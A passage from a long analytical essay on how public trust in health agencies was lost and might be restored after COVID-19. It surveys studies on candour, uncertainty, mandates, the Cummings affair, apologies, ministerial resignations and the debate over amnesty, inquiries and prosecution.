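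Official scores for pandemic preparedness had no meaningful relationship with infection rates. Infection rates were lower in countries where people had more trust in the government, and also in countries where people had more trust in one another. Assuming these relationships were causal, Bollyky and colleagues estimated that the world would have had 12.9 per cent fewer infections (uncertainty range 5.7 to 17.8) if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark. The same calculation for trust between people gave a reduction of 40.3 per cent (24.3 to 51.4).

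Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, also linked both kinds of trust to fewer deaths in a group of mainly advanced countries. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* reports lower mortality where people had expressed more trust in one another in surveys from 2002 to 2018. Because those surveys took place before the pandemic, COVID-19 deaths cannot have lowered the trust they measured, as they could have in other studies. *COVID-SCORE*, a survey of 19 badly affected countries, found that people rated their government's response lower where there were more cases, and a bad outbreak could damage trust in the same way.

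Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design their study to identify causes, and one of their results gives a reason to doubt that trust itself reduced infections. Before vaccines arrived, trust should have worked largely by persuading people to stay at home. Countries with more trust already had fewer infections in the first ten months, but the study does not report that people there cut their movements more, as it does for countries with less corruption. Trust was associated with higher vaccination rates in richer countries, which could account for some of the later difference in infections. It had no relationship with the share of infected people who died.

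They also tested each measure separately, even though countries with high trust tend to be more equal and less corrupt. A competent and honest government may both earn its citizens' trust and run good testing and quarantine. High trust and low infection rates would then occur together without one causing the other, and raising trust through better publicity alone would prevent few infections.

Trust between ordinary people had the strongest relationship with infections, but the American dispute is mainly about trust in experts and health agencies, and an agency can do little to make people trust each other. Trust in science had no significant relationship with infections. These studies make it plausible that trust helped countries control the virus, but they don't estimate how much the United States would gain if its people trusted the CDC as much as they did in 2019.

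## Experiments and panel studies: what lowers and restores trust

A poll can show that trust in an agency fell, but seldom why, because respondents lived through many events at once. Experimenters address this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different texts to read and comparing their answers. Panel researchers question the same people before and after an event. During the pandemic, both methods produced good evidence on what lowers trust. There is less evidence on what restores it, and some of the most useful studies of repair concern job interviews and political scandals.

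### Candour and its price

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes either a vague, reassuring message about a vaccine or specific information about its good or bad features. Reading about the drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it reduced their trust and increased their belief in conspiracy theories.

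Candour can therefore lose some compliance now but protect credibility for later. In a hypothetical case, describing a drawback lowers uptake of today's vaccine by 3 percentage points, while a reassuring message that turns out to be wrong lowers uptake of the next vaccine by 10. If the two vaccines matter equally, candour is the better policy whenever the reassuring message has more than a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. An official who expects to leave before the next vaccine arrives may still choose reassurance, because only the 3-point loss would fall during their tenure.

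Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, found signs of this trade-off in five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, partly about projections of the epidemic. Playing down the uncertainty in a projection could raise support in the short term, but when the projection was later reversed, the gain could shrink and trust in science could even fall. Stressing the uncertainty also eroded trust immediately in some contexts.

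They also varied who criticised the science. Criticism from Democratic politicians damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans, probably because Democrats mostly defended the scientists in 2020. Criticism from a Democrat was therefore more informative, by Goldman's reasoning about counting experts.

Another experiment tested whether disclosing uncertainty lowers trust at first and protects it later if the news gets worse. In December 2020 Stedtnitz and colleagues told 2,165 people about the safety and effectiveness of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, around the figures. The interval did not make people believe the figures less or weaken their intention to be vaccinated. Participants then learned that the vaccine had turned out worse than expected, though still within the interval. Those who had seen the interval lost less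 confidence in the vaccine than those who had not.

This protection depends on the range being honest. An agency that publishes a narrow range to look competent isn't protected when the result falls outside it. The surgeon general expressed no uncertainty when he denied that masks worked, so any later advice to wear them was bound to look like a reversal.

The two experiments seem to conflict on how much admitting uncertainty immediately lowers trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports a larger set of five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Stating uncertainty reduced trust in the numbers and their source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words, such as "there is some uncertainty", rather than in figures. The topics included unemployment and migration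 statistics, where people expect a number to exist and experts to know it roughly. A projection of deaths from a new virus is a different kind of claim, and an agency that stresses how little it knows about the future may give people reason to question why they should act on its forecast.

In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35 per cent of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said that what scientists and politicians told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91 per cent said the communication was incomprehensible and about 61 per cent said it left out key information, such as harms and uncertainties. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and those who dislike vaccines for other reasons may find it easy to blame poor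 communication.

### Doubt that the evidence does not support

Recommendations to admit uncertainty assume that the uncertainty is real. A change to a CDC web page allowed researchers to test the effect of claiming uncertainty where there is none. The page had stated the scientific consensus that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025, under health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the agency replaced this with a statement that studies had not ruled out a link.

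For *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), a team led by the psychologist Robert Böhm divided 2,989 American adults into three groups, one of which read the old wording and another the new, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. The new wording raised doubts about vaccines, lowered people's intention to vaccinate and increased science denial. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), from the University of Copenhagen, which was involved in the study, stresses that small changes in official language were enough to affect both trust and behaviour.

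This can be reconciled with Petersen's result, even though in both experiments an authority told people something unfavourable about vaccines. In the earlier experiment, the authority disclosed a drawback of a product it wanted people to accept, and a statement against the speaker's interest is a fairly good sign of honesty. On its new page, the CDC contradicted its own long-standing position and accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. Whichever position readers believed, they had to conclude that the agency either had misled them for years or was misleading them now.

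Böhm, quoted by LISAvienna, a life-science network in Vienna, recommends that agencies present uncertainty together with the overall state of the research and a clear recommendation for action. His team also wants agencies to document important changes to their messages and, where possible, test them first. This advice is sensible, but it does not resolve the hardest case, in which a layperson reads "studies have not ruled out a link" and cannot tell whether the statement reflects new evidence or new management.

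### Compulsion

Governments can also secure compliance by law, which works even on people who do not trust them. But a rule may weaken the motives of people who would have complied anyway, an effect economists call crowding out. In *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, Schmelz (2020) looked for this effect in an online survey of 4,799 Germans between 29 April and 8 May 2020.

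Her respondents rated their agreement with five measures on a scale from 0 to 4: using a contact-tracing app, being vaccinated, limiting contacts, limiting travel and wearing a mask. They rated each measure twice, once assuming the government strongly recommended it and once assuming the government made it compulsory and checked compliance. Enforcement lowered average agreement with using the app, being vaccinated and limiting contacts, and made no significant difference for masks and travel.

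Compulsion reduced support most for the app. The share of respondents who fully agreed to use it fell from 36 per cent if it was voluntary to 18 per cent if it was compulsory, and the share who did not agree at all rose from 22 to 41 per cent. Individually, 40 per cent of respondents agreed less with the app under compulsion and 12 per cent agreed more, while only 25 per cent agreed less with travel limits. A small group, 7 per cent of respondents, objected to compulsion as such and reacted negatively on all five measures.

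Seeing the two versions side by side may have encouraged people to answer them differently. Schmelz cites an earlier experiment on money transfers in which it made no difference whether participants faced one version or both. The survey answers can also be roughly checked against behaviour. Germany launched a voluntary app in June 2020, and within six weeks downloads had reached about 37 per cent of compatible phones, almost the same as the 36 per cent in the survey. The match may be partly luck, since a download is not the same as full agreement.

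Respondents with less trust in the government reacted worse to enforcement on every measure. The relationship was modest. For contacts, travel and masks, one standard deviation more distrust went with 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations more aversion to enforcement. Even so, it points to a problem for a government that has lost trust, because fewer people comply voluntarily and it meets more resistance when it turns to compulsion.

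People who trusted their fellow citizens also disliked enforcement more. Someone who expects her neighbours to behave responsibly may take a compulsory measure as a sign that the government does not. Schmelz and Bowles (2021) develop this idea in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, arguing that citizens see a legal requirement as placing them in a hierarchy and a recommendation as treating them as members of a community.

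Schmelz designed her questions to measure agreement, not compliance, and mandates can raise vaccination even where they lower enthusiasm for it. Karaivanov and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 vaccination mandates and vaccine uptake*, studied rules that required proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants. In Canadian provinces, weekly first doses rose by more than 60 per cent after governments announced the rules. In Germany, where many of Schmelz's respondents had disliked compulsion, the rules raised vaccination by an estimated 4.7 percentage points of the eligible population within 11 weeks.

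Schmelz favoured compulsion for masks and travel limits, where officials can see who complies and few people object, and to some extent for limiting contacts. She preferred a voluntary policy for vaccination, partly because two-thirds of her respondents already said they would accept a vaccine.

In *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, Schmelz and Bowles (2022) surveyed the same Germans three times. Only 3.3 per cent opposed voluntary vaccination every time, while 16.5 per cent opposed compulsory vaccination every time. Many others changed their minds between surveys, so a single survey exaggerates how fixed people's opposition is. Schmelz and Bowles think a government that imposes a mandate after promising not to may well undermine trust, but that the vaccinated majority can also lose trust in a government that does too little against the virus.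 They argue both points but do not measure how a mandate affected trust in government.

### Dominic Cummings's journey

In late March 2020, during the first British lockdown, Dominic Cummings drove about 420 kilometres from London to his family's property in Durham with his young son and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. *The Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* revealed the journey on 22 May. Three days later, Cummings defended himself at a televised press conference. He said he had made a second drive, to the town of Barnard Castle, to test whether his eyesight was good enough for the trip home. He also said he did not regret his actions, and Boris Johnson refused to dismiss him.

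Other senior figures had already resigned after breaking the rules. Scotland's chief medical officer, Catherine Calderwood, resigned in April after visiting her second home, and Neil Ferguson stepped down from SAGE in early May after a woman visited him at his flat. In *The Cummings effect*, Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020) describe Cummings as the first senior figure to break the rules without immediately apologising and resigning.

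Researchers were already running a large survey of life in the pandemic, so they had answers from before and after the Cummings story broke. They analysed 220,755 questionnaires that 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales completed between 24 April and 11 June 2020. Participants rated their confidence in the government's ability to handle the pandemic from 1 to 7. People in England rated the British government, and people in Scotland and Wales rated their devolved governments. Confidence in England began to fall on 22 May, fell fastest around 25 May, when internet searches for Cummings's name peaked, and had not recovered by mid-June.

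Something specific to the government in London explains the fall in confidence in England much better than general weariness does. By late May people were tired of restrictions and the death toll was high, but people in Scotland and Wales lived through the same epidemic, watched much of the same news and were also two months into a lockdown. If weariness had caused the fall, confidence should have dropped to a similar extent in Scotland and Wales, and it did not.

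A second comparison used the same people's answers to other questions. Their confidence that the health service would cope did not fall, nor did their confidence that people could get food and medicine. A general change of mood would probably have affected those answers too. For at least the first three weeks, people blamed the government but not the hospitals.

An alternative explanation would have to involve something that happened only in England. The best candidate is the easing of the English lockdown, which Johnson announced on 10 May and the Scottish and Welsh leaders considered premature. Confidence in England fell after that announcement, but Fancourt and colleagues found that it then stabilised and rose slightly for the two weeks before the Cummings story. The easing is therefore unlikely to have caused the second fall.

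It may still have made people readier to take offence. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) thought the affair might have been a "last straw", because trust was already lower in England. The expert also believed the lack of sanctions had reinforced a sense that there was one law for the powerful and another for everyone else. Written answers in *Public opinion about the UK government during COVID-19* support this reading. One participant wrote that the nation had become divided and angry once it was clear that influential people were not held to the same rules.

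It is harder to tell whether the affair changed behaviour. Compliance with the guidelines was already slipping before 22 May, and the gap between England and the other two countries widened over the next three weeks. But the rules now differed between the countries, and people in England were allowed to do more, so looser rules rather than lower trust could explain some of the widening. Research elsewhere makes an effect of trust plausible. According to *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic*, the central finding of earlier work is that people withdraw support from policies that demand sacrifice when they do not trust those in power.

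The study also cannot separate the effect of the journey from that of the government's defence of it, because people learned about both within days, as confidence was falling. *The Guardian*'s story alone might have caused most of the fall, in which case dismissing Cummings would have helped Johnson little. To find out whether removing the culprit helps, researchers need to compare cases where the culprit was removed with cases where the culprit stayed.

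### Apology and denial

Officials accused of a failure can admit it or deny it. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reports one of the best-known experiments on this choice. Participants were shown a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. In one version she was said not to know the relevant tax law, and in another to have filed the return wrongly on purpose to please a client. She then either apologised or denied responsibility.

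Apologising restored more trust than denial when the accusation concerned competence, but denial restored more when it concerned honesty. People seem to accept that a competent accountant can make a mistake, so they can believe an apology and a promise to do better. But they seem to treat even one deliberate deception as a sign of a dishonest character, and an apology confirms that the deception took place.

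This is a problem for health agencies, because the most common complaints about the CDC concerned honesty and goodwill more than competence. Apologizing for a contaminated test kit should be fairly safe, but apologizing for the first mask advice would confirm what critics suspect.

In a second experiment by the same researchers, when evidence of guilt later came out, people trusted the accountant more if she had apologised at the start than if she had denied it. Denial was better only when later evidence cleared her. If the result carries over from job candidates to agencies, officials have more reason to admit a fault early when they expect an inquiry with the power to demand their emails, and a reason to deny it when they expect no inquiry. Independent investigators would then encourage honesty even before they publish anything.

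Apologies by public figures do not always help. Hanania (2019), in *Does apologizing work?*, gave people accounts of two real controversies, over remarks by the senator Rand Paul on civil rights and by the economist Larry Summers on women in science. Half the participants read that the man had apologised and half that he had stood firm. The apology made no difference to Paul's support. Liberals and women were more likely to want Summers to face consequences if they read that he had apologised. These results may not apply to apologies for decisions that harmed people's health, because an apology for an offensive remark may look like an attempt to escape punishment.

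In both studies, one person spoke on their own behalf. An agency's apology usually comes from a director who did not make the mistake, as when Rochelle Walensky criticised the CDC's record in 2022. That makes the apology easier to give and perhaps less convincing.

### Do resignations help?

Resignations are easier to study than apologies because Britain has had many of them. The obvious method is to compare polls from before and after a resignation. When the Labour minister David Blunkett resigned, The Independent reported that support for his party was two points higher in interviews held after the news than in those held before it. The change was not statistically significant. A poll would need about 4,500 interviews both before and after the news for a two-point change to reach significance, so the resignation may have had a useful benefit or none.

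Looking at many resignations together solves the problem of small samples but introduces a worse one, because ministers tend to resign over the most damaging scandals. Suppose a serious scandal lowers a government's poll rating by 5 points, a mild one lowers it by 1, and a resignation restores 2. If ministers resign over every serious scandal and no mild one, governments that lost a minister end up 3 points down and those that kept one end up 1 point down. Comparing the two groups would therefore suggest that a resignation lowers support by 2 points, even though we assumed it restores 2.

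Dewan and Dowding (2005), in *The Corrective Effect of Ministerial Resignations on Government Popularity*, used the minister's age as an instrument, meaning a factor that should affect whether a minister resigns but have nothing to do with how bad the scandal is. An instrument works rather like an accidental experiment.

Imagine two sets of scandals that are equally serious on average, but involve ministers of different ages. In the first set, 60 per cent of the ministers resign and governments lose an average of 1.8 points of popularity. In the second, 40 per cent resign and governments lose 2.2 points. If the extra resignations are the only relevant difference, a 20-percentage-point rise in the resignation rate saved 0.4 points of popularity, so each resignation saved 0.4 divided by 0.2, or 2 points. These numbers are also invented, but Dewan and Dowding used the same logic. They found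 that resignations had a corrective effect, raising the government's popularity once the damage from the scandal was taken into account.

The method fails if age affects popularity in another way. Older ministers might hold more senior posts, where a scandal attracts more attention, or they might get into different kinds of trouble. The estimate also applies mainly to borderline cases, where a minister's age could affect whether they left office, and less to scandals so serious that any minister would have had to leave.

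Dewan explained the findings on a London School of Economics blog in 2011, when the defence secretary Liam Fox resigned. The research team had collected every post-war case up to 2007 in which a minister faced a serious call to resign. Scandals hurt governments in the short term, but less if the minister left. Ministers had a good chance of surviving a first scandal, but few survived a second.

Dewan gives several reasons why prime ministers often resist resignations, even if resignations help. A prime minister may wait to see whether the controversy is damaging the government. Replacements become scarcer as a government ages and uses up its talent, which fits the theoretical point that dismissal helps only if there are good successors. And ministers who see a reforming colleague forced out may decide to avoid trouble themselves. Polls taken in the weeks after a resignation would not capture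 this last effect.

The British result may not hold elsewhere. *Responsiveness in Canadian Federal Ministerial Resignations from 1945-2011*, a master's thesis by Byrne (2011), applied regressions modelled on Dewan and Dowding's to Canada and found no significant relationship between resignations and the governing party's popularity in either direction. Byrne suggests there may have been too few cases. He also used ordinary regressions, which do not correct for worse scandals causing more resignations, and this would tend to hide any benefit from resignations. One case he examined closely, the resignation of the minister Lawrence MacAulay, did follow the British pattern. Support for the government fell after the scandal and rose after MacAulay left.

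Johnson would therefore probably have recovered some support if he had dismissed Cummings. The evidence that a dismissal would help a health agency is weaker. Dewan and Dowding measured the popularity of governments, which voters judge on many things, rather than willingness to rely on an institution's advice. Ministers are also well known, while most people could not have named the head of the CDC's laboratories. A recovery in the polls also does not show that the successor is better at the job.

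### Immediate answers and lasting trust

Most of the experiments above measured what people said soon after reading a short text. Participants read it because a researcher asked them to, and no television presenter or relative told them what to make of it. Outside the laboratory, few people open a CDC web page, and those who hear about a change to it usually hear from someone with an opinion. An experiment can therefore overstate the effect of the wording and miss the effect of what other people say about it.

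The short time these studies cover is a bigger limitation. Stedtnitz's participants went from the first announcement to the disappointing result within a single experiment, while Americans lived with the first advice on masks for five weeks before it changed and have argued about it for years since. Researchers do not know whether the trust that Petersen's participants gained from an honest message would have lasted a month. Fancourt's data on the Cummings affair cover less than four weeks after the story broke. Cummings left Downing Street that November, but too much else had happened by then for his departure to show clearly whether trust returns when the person at fault leaves.

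Results from one country may also fail to hold in another. *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis*, an American panel study, reviews earlier research in which the pandemic had opposite effects on trust. In Sweden, trust in institutions and in other people rose, even among people politically distant from the governing parties. In an experiment in four European countries, reminding people of COVID-19 lowered both kinds of trust.

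None of these experiments varied who did the repairing, which is their most serious omission on the question of who should repair a failed agency. Kim's accountant always spoke for herself, and in the British scandals the prime minister usually decided. A researcher could easily show people the same account of the test-kit failure and the same list of reforms, randomly attributed to the agency's own director, a former critic now in charge, or an outside panel.

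## The argument over forgiveness, inquiry and punishment

People who agree that officials failed during the pandemic disagree about what should happen to those officials. Some would forgive them, some want an admission first, some want an investigation that blames nobody, and others want dismissals or criminal trials. Much of the argument has been between people with different kinds of failure in mind.

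### Emily Oster's amnesty

In October 2022, *The Atlantic* published "Let's Declare a Pandemic Amnesty" by Emily Oster, an economist at Brown University. She described a family hike in April 2020 on which everyone wore cloth masks she had sewn. Her four-year-old son shouted "social distancing" at a child who came too close. Outdoor precautions like these turned out to do little good. But Oster argued that people had almost no information when they made these choices, so getting them right took a good deal of luck and mistakes were not a moral failing.

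She applied this to officials as well as families. Her example was Los Angeles County's closure of its beaches in the summer of 2020, which in hindsight made no more sense than wearing masks on a hike. But she proposed leaving out "willful purveyors of actual misinformation", as quoted in a hostile Townhall commentary.

In the Connecticut Public interview *Should we declare a pandemic amnesty?*, Oster also said that arguing over who had been right was delaying work to address historic falls in test scores and in routine vaccination against diseases such as measles. She still thought she had been right to want schools open in 2020, a position critics had attacked, but she had wrongly expected vaccines to prevent all infections. She accepted that there was room for apologies and some accountability, as long as people then moved on.

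A good record is evidence of insight, but the possibility of luck makes it weaker evidence. Suppose 1,000 commentators each took a side on five yes-or-no questions about the pandemic, and 950 of them were guessing. About 30 of the guessers would get all five right. If the other 50 had real insight and were right 80 per cent of the time on each question, about 16 of them would too. A commentator with a perfect record would then have a 36 per cent chance of having real insight, about seven times the chance for a commentator picked at random. Most of those with perfect records would still have been guessing.

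The real questions were also related. Someone who opposed every restriction on principle would have been right about beaches, playgrounds and long school closures without considering each one separately. A fair test needs questions that both supporters and opponents of restrictions could get wrong.

### Admission before forgiveness

The law professor John Inazu noted in *Is it Time for Pandemic Forgiveness?* that the reactions to Oster were unforgiving and came from both sides. Conservative writers set out the objections at the greatest length.

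The American Conservative's *No Amnesty for Pandemic Tyranny* distinguishes ordinary people, who mostly did what they were told, from the experts and authorities who gave the instructions. It urges readers to forgive relatives, and even officials who apologise, but says those officials should still lose their jobs. It argues that an official's mistake may not be a moral failing but is still a failure at the job, and that the public has to keep track of such failures to know whom to trust next time.

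This answers Oster without denying that luck mattered. She argues against sanctions, and the reply is about selection, so both could be right. But the article's proposal to "throw them all out" would remove officials whose mistakes anyone in their place would have made, and some of the critics who replaced them would owe their good records to luck.

The Federalist's *There Can Be No ‘Amnesty’ On Lockdowns Without A Reckoning* objects to the word "amnesty" on the grounds that an amnesty requires an admission of guilt and a commitment to repair the harm. FEE's *The Problem With Declaring a ‘Pandemic Amnesty’* (2022) similarly objects to forgiveness without justice or accountability. The Federalist article also denies that there was much uncertainty to excuse anyone, arguing that health bodies had considered and rejected lockdowns years earlier and that critics, including those who wrote the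 Great Barrington Declaration, had published their case in 2020.

The article is wrong to predict that lockdowns will cause far more deaths than COVID-19; none of the studies compared earlier supports that. Its complaint that officials never called their predictions uncertain is stronger. Neither the WHO's early statement on airborne spread nor the surgeon general's on masks acknowledged uncertainty. An adviser who said at the time that nobody knew can fairly plead uncertainty afterwards, but bad luck does not excuse an adviser for overestimating how much she knew.

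South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission ran the best-known conditional amnesty, for political crimes under apartheid. Applicants had to disclose fully what they had done but did not have to express remorse. More than 7,000 people applied, and the commission granted amnesty to 849. It could offer amnesty in exchange for disclosure because applicants might otherwise face prosecution. Most pandemic officials face no such threat, so they have little to gain from confessing. If they are accused of dishonesty, the experiment with the accountant suggests that an admission may even reduce trust in them.

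An essayist cannot forgive on someone else's behalf. If hospital rules kept a woman from her dying mother, she can decide whether to forgive the people who made those rules, while a government can decide only whether to punish them.

### Investigation without blame

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather might make its booster rockets leak. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying why NASA launched anyway, and found that officials had followed the agency's safety procedures quite closely. Booster seals had shown damage on earlier flights that landed safely, so engineers and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

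One congressman wanted to send NASA's leaders to prison. According to a City Journal article that applied Vaughan's work to COVID-19 in the pandemic's first months, she thought punishing individuals would leave the causes in place because new leaders would "experience the same pressures". In terms of the earlier worked example, she thinks a leader's ability makes little difference in a badly designed organisation, so replacing the leader would achieve almost nothing.

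The test kit's failure partly supports her view, since the lead scientist's ability probably mattered less than the state of the laboratory. But a fault in an organisation often results from a decision by someone higher up, and if an inquiry blames only "culture", that person escapes blame. City Journal's own example of a good system is the network of agencies that Taiwan set up after the 2003 SARS epidemic to detect outbreaks, and Taiwan's leaders had to decide to create it. The article accepts that voters may remove leaders who fail and that negligent companies deserve large fines, but warns that neither measure will fix the underlying problem.

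Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, develops the approach in his book *Just Culture*. He distinguishes two meanings of accountability: punishing people for what they did, and asking them to give an account of it. He prefers the second, and would begin by asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. He also distrusts attempts to draw a fixed line between honest mistakes and negligence, because whoever draws it already knows how badly things turned out. He thinks the important question is who gets to draw it. A Senate committee, a criminal court and a panel of laboratory scientists could classify the same decision to release the test kit in three different ways.

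### How protected testimony works

Aviation has the most developed system of this kind. Under international rules, air accident investigators may seek only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Any legal proceedings are supposed to be separate. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's licence. Federal law bars the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

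A second system collects reports of mistakes that caused no accident. The FAA started it in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the following year. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes anything that would identify them, and researchers study the reports for patterns. If the FAA learns of a mistake another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

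The bargain suits honest mistakes. People do not choose to make them, so the threat of a penalty prevents few of them. Little is lost by dropping it, and investigators hear about dangers they would otherwise miss. Dropping the penalty for deception is riskier because people choose to deceive, and the penalty gives them a reason not to. A witness who has already lied to protect himself may also lie to the investigator. Air investigators can partly guard against this by using flight recorders, which do not depend on anyone's memory. A pandemic inquiry has only emails and minutes, which a dishonest official can delete.

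Protecting testimony can also ruin a later prosecution. In 1987 Congress gave the White House aide Oliver North limited immunity so that he would testify about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of offences including destroying documents. An appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1991.

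Britain tried a narrower promise in its inquiry into the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. The attorney general promised not to use witnesses' own spoken evidence to prosecute them, though prosecutors could still use documents and what other people said. Companies involved in refurbishing the tower had wanted such a promise before their staff would answer questions, and some survivors feared it would protect the guilty.

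### Calls for punishment

In February 2021 the British medical journal *The BMJ* published *Covid-19: Social murder, they wrote*, an editorial by Kamran Abbasi, then its executive editor. Friedrich Engels had used "social murder" for the early deaths that living conditions caused among the English working class. Abbasi applied the phrase to politicians who accepted tens of thousands of deaths for the sake of population immunity or the economy. He asked how many people had to die before a minister or chief adviser resigned, and mentioned manslaughter, criminal negligence and misconduct in public office as possible charges.

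His remedies are milder than his title suggests. He admits that criminal charges would be slow and hard to prove. He first asks for a rapid, forward-looking public inquiry that does not apportion blame. He then suggests voting leaders out, though he notes research suggesting that leaders who mishandle a pandemic may not lose votes. He also suggests extending the International Criminal Court's powers to cover governments' failures in pandemics.

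Abbasi and The Federalist both reject uncertainty as an excuse. Abbasi calls the claim that there was no playbook a self-serving lie. But he thinks governments should have imposed restrictions sooner, while The Federalist argues that they should never have imposed lockdowns, so they cannot both be right that the correct policy was clear in early 2020. Their disagreement somewhat supports Oster, though one side may simply have misread good evidence.

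On the American right, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky has led the calls to prosecute Fauci. Supporters can argue that fear of prison would restrain officials whom voters cannot remove, and that the law should apply to those who made the rules as it did to people fined for breaking them. But an adviser who fears prosecution may choose whatever is easiest to defend in court, such as recommending that everything close or giving no advice at all.

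Italy had already prosecuted experts over their advice. In 2009 an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila, days after government scientific advisers met to discuss the risk. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil-protection official of manslaughter for reassuring residents, and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the scientists but upheld the conviction of the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, with a reduced sentence. Before the earthquake, he had told a television interviewer that the smaller tremors were a good sign because they released energy. The courts ultimately distinguished between failing to predict an earthquake and giving people reassurance that the science did not support.

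### Error, negligence and concealment

The four positions conflict less once the kinds of conduct are separated.

| Conduct | What an investigator has to show | Possible pandemic example | Response that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The decision was reasonable given what people knew | Expecting the first vaccines to prevent all infections | Forgiveness and a no-blame investigation |
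| Negligence | A competent person in the same post would have taken more care | Releasing the CDC's test kit after a check suggested it could fail a third of the time | Admission and repair, and dismissal if a better successor is available |
| Concealment | The person knowingly hid the truth or the record of it | Using private email to keep discussions out of official files | Prosecution or another penalty |

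Where a decision belongs in this table depends on what the official knew, so investigation has to come before both forgiveness and punishment. This may be why Abbasi put an inquiry first. The need for investigation is also a reason to treat concealment more severely than its direct harm might suggest. An official who destroys records makes it impossible to tell whether colleagues were unlucky or careless, and honest colleagues lose the evidence that would have cleared them.

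The first mask advice does not fit clearly into one row, because outsiders cannot tell how far it was an honest reading of poor evidence. A British bill introduced in September 2025, known as the Hillsborough Law, would require officials to be candid with inquiries and make it a crime to mislead the public in seriously improper ways. It is named after the 1989 stadium disaster, which was followed by a police cover-up. A prosecutor using such a law against an adviser would still have to prove what the adviser believed.

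### What the British inquiry can do

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has strong powers to investigate but none to punish. The Inquiries Act 2005 forbids its chair, Heather Hallett, to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, although she may state facts from which others could infer it. She can demand documents and summon witnesses, and deliberately destroying relevant evidence is a crime. The government refused to hand over Boris Johnson's unedited messages and notebooks, but the High Court ruled in her favour in July 2023.

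Other evidence had already been deleted, and Hallett could not recover it. Jason Leitch, Scotland's national clinical director, had told colleagues in a message that deleting WhatsApp messages was his "pre-bed ritual". Hallett could question him about this in public, and he told the Inquiry that it was a flippant exaggeration.

In Bovens's terms the Inquiry is a forum, but any penalty has to come from voters, employers or courts. The most senior politicians had little left to lose by the time Hallett judged their decisions in November 2025, because Johnson and Matt Hancock had already left parliament and their party had lost power.

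By then the Inquiry had cost close to £200 million, and government departments had spent about £100 million more responding to it. Sweden's review was closer to the rapid one Abbasi wanted. Its government appointed a commission in June 2020, which reported on the care of older people that December and finished in February 2022. The commission relied mainly on documents and interviews, without Hallett's long public hearings. It still held the current and previous governments ultimately responsible for weaknesses in elderly care that they had known about. A thorough inquiry has advantages, including sworn testimony and a hearing for bereaved families, but if its lessons take five years, they may come too late for the next emergency.

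British ministers can ignore an inquiry's recommendations. In January 2025 the government responded to the ten in Hallett's first report, on preparedness, without committing to her most ambitious proposal, a permanent independent body to check Britain's preparations for emergencies. That autumn it held a large national pandemic exercise, as she had advised. The government has also responded to the 19 recommendations in her second report, but a formal response is only a promise, and keeping it may take years.

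Parliament has usually lost interest by then. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, looked at 68 inquiries since 1990 and found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six. In 2024 a House of Lords committee proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to check what governments do with inquiries' recommendations. This committee would do part of what Maskin and Tirole wanted independent evaluators to do, since ministers would know that it would report on them while they were still in office.

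The clearest penalties for British leaders came from the police and Parliament, and were for personal conduct rather than the quality of their policies. In April 2022 police fined Johnson and his finance minister, Rishi Sunak, for attending a gathering in Downing Street that broke lockdown rules. In June 2023 a parliamentary committee found that Johnson had deliberately misled MPs about such gatherings. He had resigned his seat a few days earlier, after seeing the committee's conclusions.

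### Ministers before French and Italian courts

France has a special court for crimes that ministers commit in office. In September 2021 its investigating judges placed Agnès Buzyn, health minister until February 2020, under formal investigation for endangering lives. France's highest court annulled the decision in January 2023 because the offence requires breaching a specific safety duty set by law, not just a general duty to protect the public. In July 2025 the judges dropped the whole case, which also covered the former prime minister Édouard Philippe and Buzyn's successor, Olivier Véran.

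Italian prosecutors in Bergamo, one of the first European cities to be overwhelmed, accused the former prime minister Giuseppe Conte and his health minister, Roberto Speranza, of failures in early 2020. Their main accusation against Conte was that he had not sealed off two nearby towns. Their expert, the microbiologist Andrea Crisanti, estimated that doing so on 27 February would have prevented 4,148 deaths. A court for ministers dismissed the case against both men in June 2023, partly because nobody had shown that the 57 victims named in the accusation would have been among those saved.

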